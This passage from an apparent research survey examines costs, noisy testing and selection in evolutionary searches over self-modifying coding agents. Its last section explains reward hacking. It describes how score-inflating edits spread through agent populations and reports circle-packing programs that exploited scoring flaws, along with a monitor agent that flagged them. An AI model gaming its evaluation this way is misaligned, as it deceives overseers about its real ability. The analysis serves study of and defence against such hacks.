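The first two stages of testing account for about three quarters of the total cost. The third stage added roughly $820 for each agent tested there. If four agents reached it, about $2,000 would be left for writing all 80 edits, or about $25 each.

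This estimate is rough. In the ablation where the original agent made every edit, 26 children passed the first stage, and the same arithmetic gives $12,250 for testing them, but Zhang and colleagues put the whole run at about $10,000. The agents in that run were probably cheaper to operate, since better agents tended to use the model more. Even if the true price in the main run was a fifth lower than $5.83, the first two stages would still have taken about 60% of the money.

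Without stages, testing every child on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. On Polyglot, with the cheaper o3-mini, 60 tasks cost $5, so testing all 80 children would have cost at most $400. Writing the edits may well have cost more than that.

These figures also weaken the case for the archive. The full system beat the version without an archive by 27 points on SWE-bench, but it cost about $22,000, more than twice the other version's roughly $10,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the cheaper one has stalled, but nobody tested this by spending another $12,000 on it.

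### What other searches cost

Weng and colleagues, who breed from two parents at a time, estimate that a run costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. They name testing as the main cost. To save money, they used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for the first two thirds of the SWE-bench search. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $120 with that model and $370 with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

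Testing takes a smaller share when the tasks are short. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds used 33 million tokens to write edits and another 50.6 million, or 60% of the total, to test the agents on paper prediction and robot rewards. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and companies charge for models by the token.) At the rates they give, full tests would take about 73% of the tokens on Polyglot but 25% on mathematics grading.

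Token counts leave out any testing that doesn't use a language model. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes a search that rewrote ABC, a large program for designing computer chips. The tokens cost about $2,400, and 68% of them were used to study ABC's code before the search began. Each round of changes cost $60 to $80 in tokens, but testing kept 87 processor nodes busy for two to three hours.

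A search that doesn't score its agents on tasks can be cheap. Yang and colleagues spent between $4 and $7 on ten generations of such a search, not counting the tests they ran afterwards to see whether the agents had improved.

### Breeding against plain sampling

Almost any method should find something good after thousands of dollars' worth of attempts. The simplest alternative to evolution is best-of-N, which samples N independent programs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If best-of-N does as well for the same money, there is no benefit to keeping an archive and choosing parents from it.

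Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, the open-source system they had used on the circle problem, with best-of-N and with a method they call sequential conditioned sampling. ShinkaEvolve stores programs in an archive. For each new attempt, it chooses a parent and a few other programs as inspiration, and puts them all in the prompt. Sequential conditioned sampling asks the model for a batch of programs, then asks for another batch while showing it a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. It uses scores only to pick the final winner.

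Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, and used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family with the same minimal instructions. Other comparisons covered machine-learning competitions and programming contests. In the machine-learning competitions, the rival method was AIDE, which keeps building on its best program so far.

| Problems | Limit for each problem | Evolutionary system | Best-of-N did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
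|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Best-of-N did not do well in the first two rows. On the mathematical problems, it beat ShinkaEvolve twice, tied twice and lost five times. Sequential sampling won four times, tied twice and lost three times. Because sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, the results suggest that carefully choosing which programs to inherit from matters less than the designers of these systems assumed, not that inheritance is useless.

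Many of the margins were tiny. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and best-of-N 2.632. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run might have changed several of the results. The simple methods were faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can test many independent programs at once.

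### A better problem beat a better search

The largest improvement in one of these experiments came from changing the problem. The task was to lower an upper bound in a mathematical result called an uncertainty inequality. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521 and got no further.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions and improve them more easily. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, while searching within the old one had lowered it by only 0.0002.

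Here people changed the search space, the set of programs the search can reach, and no search method could have made up for a poor search space. The same may be true of agents. If the tools an agent needs lie outside the code it is allowed to edit, a better rule for choosing parents won't help. But this is a striking result on one problem, and an AI system might also learn to reformulate problems itself.

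In another experiment, closer to self-modification, Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve and best-of-N to design harnesses that help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer questions from a mathematics competition. The search covered 50 harnesses with best-of-N and about 60 with ShinkaEvolve. When the researchers retested the best harness from each method ten times, they found no clear difference between the two.

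Both winners did worse than a much simpler harness that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The scores were noisy, so both searches chose harnesses that had scored well partly by luck. When the researchers tested the top candidates from best-of-N more thoroughly, they found one that did about as well as a vote among ten answers. An outside model wrote every harness in this experiment, so no harness had to write its own successor.

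### The same number of tokens for everyone

A limit on the number of programs can be unfair, because some methods use far more text to produce each one. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) instead gave every search 600,000 tokens per problem, counting all of the model's input and output, including its reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that many tokens cost about four dollars.

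The problems were 40 programming contests from ALE-Bench. A typical one requires a program that plans a good patrol route on unseen maps. Each search could test its programs on a few public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Each method ran three times on every problem.

| Search | How it uses earlier programs | Programs tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Doesn't use them | 96 | 1,426 |
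| ShinkaEvolve | Breeds from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent refinement | Revises a program for six turns, then starts again | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Makes short attempts, mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

In independent refinement, the model writes a program, gets its results on the public cases, and revises it. After six turns, it starts again from the problem statement. The search submits the best program from any attempt. Independent refinement scored an average of 158 points more than ShinkaEvolve and 133 more than best-of-N, using unrounded scores. It did better than ShinkaEvolve on 32 of the 40 problems.

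Plain sampling therefore didn't beat breeding here either. ShinkaEvolve's 27 programs did about as well as best-of-N's 96, so breeding produced better programs on average. But each bred program used about 3.6 times as many tokens, which cancelled the advantage.

Independent refinement is itself a small evolutionary search, with one parent, a lineage of at most six programs, and no archive. Revising a program in response to its test results helped, but passing programs from one attempt to the next made no clear difference. FlashEvolve, which Xu and colleagues designed to pass programs between attempts, scored 18 points below independent refinement, a gap that chance could easily explain.

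OpenEvolve, a second archive-based system and an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, did no better. It divides its programs into five groups and tries to keep both simple and complex ones. In a separate comparison with more public cases and slightly different scoring, it tested 26 programs per problem and finished 207 points below independent refinement.

### Why an archive makes each program more expensive

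A language model processes the whole prompt each time it writes a program, so every old program in the prompt adds to the tokens it must process. If a problem statement takes 3,000 tokens and each program takes 2,000, for example, including one old program lengthens the prompt from 3,000 tokens to 5,000.

| What the model reads | Tokens read | Tokens written | Programs for 600,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
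| Statement only | 3,000 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Statement and one parent | 5,000 | 2,000 | 85 |
| Statement, parent and two other programs | 9,000 | 2,000 | 54 |

In this example, the two extra programs make up 44% of the longest prompt. Xu and colleagues measured that inspiration programs made up 46% of ShinkaEvolve's prompts. ShinkaEvolve used 25,900 tokens for each program it tested, partly because a fifth of its requests for a new program produced nothing it could test.

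Counting tokens exaggerates the disadvantage, because companies charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it writes. On ten of the problems, 600,000 tokens cost $3.56 for an earlier configuration of ShinkaEvolve, $4.42 for FlashEvolve and $6.11 for best-of-N. If each method had been given the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens, ShinkaEvolve could have tested more programs.

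That would probably not have closed the gap with refinement. In another set of runs, Xu and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve 1.2 million tokens, twice as many as FlashEvolve. ShinkaEvolve tested 47 programs and FlashEvolve tested 39, but ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points lower. It therefore also gained less from each program, so the tokens it used to read the archive explain only part of its poor result.

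Working longer on each program can be a better use of a search's budget than testing more programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compares OpenEvolve with Vesper, in which coding agents write the candidates. Vesper's tokens cost over three times as much, so the researchers raised OpenEvolve's budget until both had spent about $392. Vesper tested fewer programs but found better ones.

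But a coding agent doesn't have to do every part of the search. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) presents EvoTrias, which uses expensive coding agents only to write programs. Other parts of the system interpret past results and choose where to search next. EvoTrias led on six of seven mathematics tasks while using about a third as many tokens as CORAL-4, which relies more heavily on coding agents.

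Xu and colleagues also note limits to their result. They had to adapt ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve to count tokens, and the original developers might have set them up better. On ten contests held after the model's training data ended, best-of-N scored 75.2, slightly higher than independent refinement at 73.2. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the searches they tried had similar scores.

### Do these results apply to agents that edit themselves?

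These studies mostly search for programs outside the agent, which changes the costs. Checking a circle packing costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money goes on writing programs. ShinkaEvolve's 25,900 tokens cost roughly 17 cents at the prices Xu and colleagues paid, while testing a coding agent on ten SWE-bench tasks costs about $58. A few old programs in the prompt would add almost nothing to the $58, and could easily save more than they cost if they prevented one bad child.

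An archive also keeps earlier working versions of a self-modifying agent, so the search can continue if an agent breaks its own editing tool and can no longer repair itself. ShinkaEvolve doesn't face this danger, because a broken program doesn't harm the model that writes the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations favor an archive, although the runs they compare didn't cost the same.

The cost of evolving an agent can also be spread over all its later work. AIDE²'s best agent scored 1,790 on ten ALE-Bench problems with a limit of five dollars per problem. Xu and colleagues also ran independent refinement with the same model and a similar limit, which scored 1,566. They point out that the limit does not include the eight-day search that produced the agent. Refinement is probably the better choice for someone with only ten problems to solve, but evolving an agent first might be better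 for thousands.

If every attempt costs $5.83, raising the share of tasks an agent solves from 20% to 50% cuts the cost per solution from about $29 to about $12. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 search would then pay for itself after roughly 1,260 solved tasks. Breaking even would take longer if the evolved agent cost more to run. A user who could download OpenHands, which did about as well on the same tasks, would never recover the money.

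One experiment on self-modifying agents, in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, comes close to a comparison with best-of-N. The researchers made 96 edited versions of a simple coding agent, half of them children of the original and half grandchildren. They compared the best of the 96 with the result of a search that chose parents by the success of their clades, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. Each figure is the average of 12 runs on held-out tasks. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python exercises.

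| Model and tasks | Original agent | Best of 96 edits | Clade search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |

The clade search scored higher all four times, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. That is modest evidence for breeding, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers chose the best of the 96 using only 16 exercises, each repeated four times, while the clade search chose its winner using 48 or 64 exercises. Some of the difference may come from choosing the winner more reliably.

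A decisive experiment would start several searches from the same agent, with the same model, prompts and permitted edits. One would breed from an archive, one would always build on the best agent, one would make short chains of edits and return to the original agent after each chain, and one would make only independent edits to the original. Each search would have the same total amount of money to spend on writing and testing edits. The researchers would repeat each search several times and compare the winners on held-out tasks. They would do this at more than one budget, because an archive may help only in a long search.

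Five runs of each method would cost about $440,000 on SWE-bench at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price. The same experiment on Polyglot would cost about $30,000 at the price Weng and colleagues paid.

### Predicting which edits will help

If testing takes most of the money, a search can save money by not testing bad edits. The method in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* tries to predict an edit's value from its text. A separate model converts the text into 1,536 numbers, which the program reduces to eight. A simple formula then combines these eight with the parent's success rate to estimate how well the child will do. The formula was fitted to the 96 edits in the table above.

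During the search, the agent proposes eight edits at a time and the program tests only the one with the highest estimate. Over 24 rounds, it tests 24 of the 192 proposals. On Polyglot, these tests took 1,536 task attempts. Preparing the formula had already taken another 7,680, mostly to test the 96 examples. Testing the original agent brought the total to 9,280, the same number the researchers allowed the clade search.

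So the method saved no tests overall. With the same number of tests, its agents scored higher on average in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it may be due to chance. The method's predictions were weak, scoring between 0.18 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the edits and 0 means no relationship. The method would be more attractive if one set of examples could serve many searches, but here every run prepared its own.

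Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, use predictions to improve an edit before testing it. Their system extends the hyperagents described earlier. After an agent drafts an edit, a forecasting program uses a language model to predict how the child will do on each task. If the forecast is worse than the parent's actual score, the agent is shown the forecast and can revise the edit once. The system then tests the child, whatever the forecast.

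In one case, a draft left part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, so the code could not run. The forecast gave every task an 88% chance of ending unfinished. The agent repaired the quotation marks, and the resulting child solved 11 tasks. A syntax check would have caught this fault using almost no compute, but it can't test whether a working edit is useful.

The agents also rewrite the forecasting program using its past mistakes. A new version replaces the old one only if it predicts later results more accurately.

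Over 40 rounds on Polyglot, the best agents gained a median of 13.25 points on held-out tasks, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents. But a full run with forecasts used about 170 million tokens on average, compared with 49 million without them. Forecasts and revisions used some of the extra tokens, and testing used some because more children did well enough to qualify for the full set of tests.

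For a fairer comparison, Xie and colleagues averaged the best score so far over a fixed number of tokens, so finding good agents early raised the average. With about 44 million tokens each, the system with forecasts scored 10.9% higher. It got better results sooner with the same number of tokens, but its advantage was much smaller than the gain over full runs suggests.

It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. In another version, the agent reconsidered every draft once, with no forecast. Its children solved 29.25% of the first ten tasks on average, almost the same as the 29.5% for the main system and far above the 17% for ordinary hyperagents. Adding a forecast to every reconsideration raised this to 36.5%, but increased average token use per run from 139 million to 208 million. When each version had about 146 million tokens, the main system scored 3.9% higher on the combined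 measure than reconsideration without forecasts, but with only five runs of each, the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

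## Why is testing the copies the bottleneck?

A language model can write dozens of edits in an afternoon, but they help a search only if testing shows which ones are good. Testing already accounts for most of the cost of many searches, and a bigger budget doesn't solve every problem. Small improvements are hard to distinguish from random variation between runs, a test stops being useful once every copy passes it, and some tasks take so long that a search has time for only a few generations.

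### How luck picks the winner

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. Its score on a set of tasks will usually miss 50% by a few points. The standard error, which is the typical size of that miss, is

*√(success rate × (1 − success rate) / number of tasks)*

The standard error is 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. A search makes the problem worse because it picks the highest score out of many. If 40 equally good agents take the test, the highest score will on average be about 2.16 standard errors too high by luck alone.

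| Tasks per agent | Standard error | How much better the best of 40 equal agents looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 34 points |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 5 points |

Confirming a small gain takes a very large test. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks, the number of independent tasks that each must attempt is

*tasks per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / gain²*

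The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gain at 80%. Detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9,800 tasks per agent. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's $5.83 a task, that is about $57,000 per agent, more than twice the cost of the whole search. Detecting a gain of 10 points takes only about 390 tasks per agent, or $2,300, because a gain five times as large needs a twenty-fifth as many tasks.

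The Darwin Gödel Machine's overall improvement is much more certain than the value of any single edit. Luck can't explain a rise of 30 points on 200 tasks. But with only 60 tasks, an edit worth 2 points would have been almost impossible to tell from a useless one.

Real agents' scores also vary enough between runs to hide small gains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores from repeated runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median of 1.5, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that gains of 2 to 3 points, which are common in published comparisons, fall within the variation of a single run on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. In most comparisons in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the gap between the best and worst coding agents was about as large as the gap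 between two runs of one agent.

### Can a search recognize a good edit?

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods for evolving the prompts, notes and code around a frozen model, and ran 1,030 separate searches. They argue that these methods already propose good changes but can't identify them.

Zeng and colleagues studied selection most closely on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. A model wrote 100 "skills", short documents of advice for the agent, and the agent tried 11 tasks many times with each skill. They then compared the first attempts with the later ones. Given two skills, results from the first attempts were higher for the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models that read the full logs did no better.

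Such errors can add up over a search. Zeng and colleagues took 16 finished searches and retested every version with eight attempts per task, where the searches had used one. By the searches' own scores, the agents had improved by about 7 to 9 points. In the retests, the change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2.

Good edits were available, but the tests missed them because their benefits were small. In another pool of 100 skills, the best one solved 57.5% of its attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. That lead is weak evidence that the skill was better, because each skill had only 160 attempts, and luck alone could give the best of 100 equally good skills a lead of about that size. A better test compared the real pool with a simulated one in which all skills were equally good. When the researchers picked the best skill for each task, the real pool scored about 3.3 points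 higher than the simulated one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its more promising children on 60 tasks, a far stronger test than one or two attempts at each of 11 tasks, so its choices are probably better than chance. Noise is also much less of a problem when a program always gets the same score, as in the circle-packing searches. Zeng and colleagues did not study searches of that kind.

Their results also cast doubt on published rankings of search methods. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and only six of the results were averages over more than one search. To confirm a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench, researchers would have to run each method about 23 times. Some published leads are much larger, but most of those that Zeng and colleagues audited came from shortcuts in the scoring.

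### The majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues evolved harnesses for competition mathematics, but a simple majority vote outperformed the evolved harnesses. Selection was noisy because the searches chose harnesses by their answers to the 2024 questions of an American competition, with three attempts at each question. On the 2025 questions, the chosen harnesses' accuracy fell by more than 10 points, while the majority vote's accuracy fell by only about 5. Harder questions therefore explain only part of the harnesses' drop, and much of the rest is probably because some were chosen for lucky scores.

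More attempts would have reduced the noise, but Gideoni and colleagues estimate that bringing the standard deviation down to half a point would take over 60 attempts at each question, more than 20 times as many as the searches used.

### Getting more out of each test

Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because tasks that both always solve or both always fail cancel out. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) measured the remaining noise with three identical runs of one robot agent. The runs solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 of the tasks changed between success and failure. On average, two runs differed on about 26% of the tasks.

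If a coding agent varied as much as this, a paired test could detect a 2-point gain with about 5,100 tasks per agent, roughly half as many as before. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each agent would have to attempt each one about ten times. That would show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but a gain on other tasks would still be uncertain.

Even with pairing, the robot researchers could not reliably detect gains below 14 points on 33 tasks with three attempts at each. They chose a lenient rule for keeping edits, which an edit with no effect would pass about 28% of the time, and based their claims only on held-out tasks. This is a sensible compromise, because a search can carry some useless edits as long as nobody reports its internal scores as the result.

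Testing in stages reduces the work by testing only the most promising agents thoroughly. Suppose a search gives 40 agents 60 tasks each, then gives the best eight 200 new tasks each and chooses the winner by the new scores alone. That takes 4,000 attempts, while giving every agent all 260 tasks would take 10,400. If the eight finalists are equally good, the winner's score will be about 5 points too high on average, compared with 14 after the first stage. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that retesting only the top fifth of harnesses costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly.

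A short first stage also discards some good agents. In a ten-task test, an agent that solves 50% of tasks on average has about a one-in-four chance of scoring lower than one that solves 40%. A final test on held-out tasks gives the winner an unbiased score, but it can't recover a better agent that the search has already discarded.

### When every copy passes

Even a test without noise can become too easy to guide a search. If every agent in the archive solves all 60 tasks, their identical scores give no basis for choosing one parent over another. Some of the agents may be better at harder work, but these tasks don't measure that.

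People can add harder tasks as long as they can write and mark them. Marking is difficult for work without an answer key, such as scientific papers, so some searches use a language model as the judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that evolved a paper-writing agent, with a fixed AI reviewer accepting or rejecting its papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. The papers were not necessarily good, but a reviewer that accepted every paper could no longer help the search to improve them.

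The search can select only for improvements that the test measures. Iacob argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that an agent can never become better than its test, which is slightly too strong, because an agent can improve by accident in ways the test doesn't measure.

### Evolving the test as well

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from a hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors keep evolving too. It chooses parents by their clades, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but each version in its archive contains evaluators as well as agents. A paper writer and a paper reviewer, for example, share one folder of code, and both can change. The search runs in phases:

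1. The controlling program freezes one evaluator, which scores all the agents' work during the phase.
2. The search also produces rival evaluators and tests them on trusted examples, such as papers that human reviewers have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the phase, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the trusted examples.
4. After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

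The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, set so that the true accuracy has about a 95% chance of being higher. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 64%, while one that is right on 85 of 100 gets 78%. This prevents a rival evaluator from taking over after a short run of luck.

Step 4 is necessary because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. Eight acceptances out of ten from a lenient evaluator may mean less than five out of ten from a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in one experiment, outdated evidence piled up, better evaluators stopped replacing existing ones, and the search kept returning to the same agents. To limit the amount of rescoring, the program waits until the number of evaluations has doubled before it checks whether to make another replacement.

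The comparison below is with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluator never changes. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software tasks.

| Held-out work | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers that a panel of four AI reviewers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

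The coding gains were two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, with one search per method, so they could easily be luck. Coding also has ordinary tests, and the evolving code reviewer only added a second signal to those tests.

The gain in paper writing is much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writer, but the other three also preferred that writer's papers, accepting 44% of them on average, compared with 26% of the fixed-evaluator writer's. The winning writer took about five times as many tokens to find as the fixed-evaluator one. Another writer from the same search took about as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator one and still had 38.8% of its papers accepted. No human expert judged any of the papers.

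The proofs are less convincing. Without the grader that evolved alongside the prover, the averages were 4.03 and 3.60, and a human-designed prover scored 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also used the method to correct a bias. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. In the evolving search, each new reviewer earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind. However, it matched the human decisions only 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer. Nobody checked whether the two sets of papers were equally good, so equal acceptance rates may not be fair.

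Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted examples still limit what the evaluators can become. If the examples are poor, the evaluators can drift, and even good examples tie them to the standards of the people who made the original decisions. The method should help most where judging work is easier than doing it and someone already has a good collection of judgments. The University of Cambridge account calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can go.

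### Slow tests

Testing still used 65% to 70% of the tokens in most of these searches, and a single attempt on DeepSWE could take up to three hours. With enough computers, an agent can attempt all its tasks at once, so a larger budget shortens the test, but never to less than the time the longest task takes. A child can't be evaluated as a possible parent until its results are in.

| Time for one task | Time for 80 generations in a row, testing only |
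|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13 hours |
| 3 hours | 10 days |
| 1 day | 80 days |
| 1 month | nearly 7 years |

A search can save time by testing many children in each generation and running fewer generations. The best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine was six edits away from the original, so a search may need far fewer than 80 generations in a row. But those six edits still had to come one after another, so even six generations would take a long time if agents take on work that lasts weeks or if each test requires training a new model.

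Some fields have tests that are both fast and reliable. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on the performance of computer systems, such as networks, databases and schedulers, is one of them. To find out whether a new scheduling method is faster, a researcher runs it on a typical workload and measures the time. Checking that the method still works correctly, for example that it has scheduled every task, is usually easy too. Researchers can often run these tests in a simulator, which may be orders of magnitude faster than the real system.

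Cheng and colleagues applied OpenEvolve to several such problems. One search found a method for distributing the parts of a language model across processors. The method ran five times as fast as the best one they knew of. Another search reduced the cost of running jobs on spare cloud computers, which are cheap because the provider can take them back at any time. It saved about 30% more than a method designed by experts. Most searches took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars.

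The search automates designing and evaluating solutions, which took up around 40% of research time in a survey of about 30 graduate students. People still have to choose the problem and build the test, a simulator that behaves like the real system. If the simulator is inaccurate, the search may find a method that works only there. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up, repeats that solutions in this field are easy to check, but also that good simulators of operating systems and databases are hard to build.

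*From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) is less optimistic about databases and similar systems, where testing a design with different workloads, numbers of parallel processes and kinds of failure can make one round last hours and a whole project last weeks. Whether tests are quick therefore depends on the problem, even in a field where many tests are.

### Choosing edits without scores

If scores are noisy, limited and slow, a search might do without them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that never runs its new agents on benchmark tasks during the search. In each generation, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The system builds each one separately from the same parent and checks that the result runs and follows the rules. The model then reads all the working versions,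 decides which changes fit together, and writes one child that combines them.

In one case, the first version could report whether a command had failed but timed out when the command produced a lot of output. The second could read all the output but didn't report failures. The child that combined them could read all the output and report failures.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines. All three started from the same agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the frozen model. The two older systems used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and none of the three used the other two benchmarks for this purpose. Each score is the average of three searches.

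| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The two older systems have an advantage in the SWE-bench Pro column because they chose their agents by scores on those same tasks. Their agents gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks, so they may have adapted to the tasks used to select them. Selecting by score doesn't always produce such narrow gains, though. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did best on the two benchmarks that no search had used, but by smaller margins.

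The first child that ELITE accepted in one of these searches helps to explain how a search can succeed without scores. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven separate versions that were combined to make it. Six of them solved between 77% and 83% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, up from 60% for the starting agent, while the seventh solved only 3.3%. Almost any reasonable edit to the starting agent was a large improvement, so there was little need to choose between edits. The combined child solved 81.7%, and the rest of the search added only 5 percentage points.

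SelfSearch, built by Yang and colleagues, learns from its editing sessions. It runs two lineages in parallel. One looks for missing abilities, and the other tries to get better at changing course when a plan fails. In each generation, both agents read the records of the last two editing sessions, including failed commands. One agent built a text-search tool because a long record was cut off when it tried to read it. It later used the tool to find related code while repairing software.

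With GPT-5.6 models, the two final agents solved 55.1% and 44.9% of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 43.8% for the original agent. With DeepSeek-V4 models, they solved 73.0% and 71.9%, up from 65.2%. On other benchmarks, SelfSearch did about as well as two searches that used scores, and it cost less. But those searches scored agents on only ten tasks. On a test that small, the score of an agent that solves 80% of its tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the scores gave the searches very little guidance.

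ELITE and SelfSearch both still need a test at the end. ELITE's automatic checks show only that a child runs properly, and two of the five children it accepted in one search scored lower than their parents. The two final agents from the SelfSearch run with GPT-5.6 scored 10 points apart on Terminal-Bench, but nothing in the run itself showed which was better. A developer who used that benchmark to choose between them would need new tasks to measure the chosen agent fairly.

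Testing only at the end takes much less compute than testing every child, because there are fewer agents to test and the total gain is easier to detect than the gain from one edit. But a harmful edit can go unnoticed for several generations while the search keeps building on it.

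## What happens when copies learn to score without improving?

Suppose one in ten agents in a population carries an edit that raises its score without making it better at fixing bugs. If the higher score gives these agents 50% more children than the others, and the children keep the edit, 14% of the next generation will carry it, and about 86% will after ten generations.

A formula called the Price equation describes this kind of change for any trait. Harris writes it in two parts:

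*change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to child*

Relative fitness is an agent's fitness divided by the population's average. The covariance is positive if agents with the trait tend to have more children. Here it is 0.043, which raises the share from 10% to 14.3%. The second part is zero because the children keep the edit. The equation doesn't depend on why an agent scores well, so a useless edit spreads as fast as a useful one that adds the same number of points. Harris's result about deceptive programs is a long-run version of this effect.

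Reward hacking is when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Luck also produces misleading scores, but children don't inherit luck. Suppose two agents can each really fix 50% of bugs, and both score 60%. One was lucky, while the other has an edit that adds ten points to every score. On a new test of the same kind, the lucky agent and its children will probably score about 50%, while the other agent and its children will still score about 60%. Adding more tasks of the same kind therefore corrects for luck but makes the hack more convincing. Judging an agent by its clade has the same weakness, because a hack that the whole family inherits raises all of their scores.

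In the circle-packing problem, the best known sum of radii is about 2.636, but some programs in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* scored over ten billion by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers warn that one such program can dominate the choice of parents. In some runs of their system, Vesper, a second agent read each new program and kept suspected hacks from becoming parents. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it flagged 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, and it flagged none with a smaller model.

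Yet the runs without this check found valid packings as good as those from the best run with it. One reason may be that Vesper chooses parents by rank, taking 70% of them from the top fifth of programs. A program that scores ten billion is therefore no more likely to be chosen than any other in the top fifth. There were only two runs per setting, so this is weak evidence that a search can succeed despite hacks.

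### Loopholes in earlier evolutionary searches

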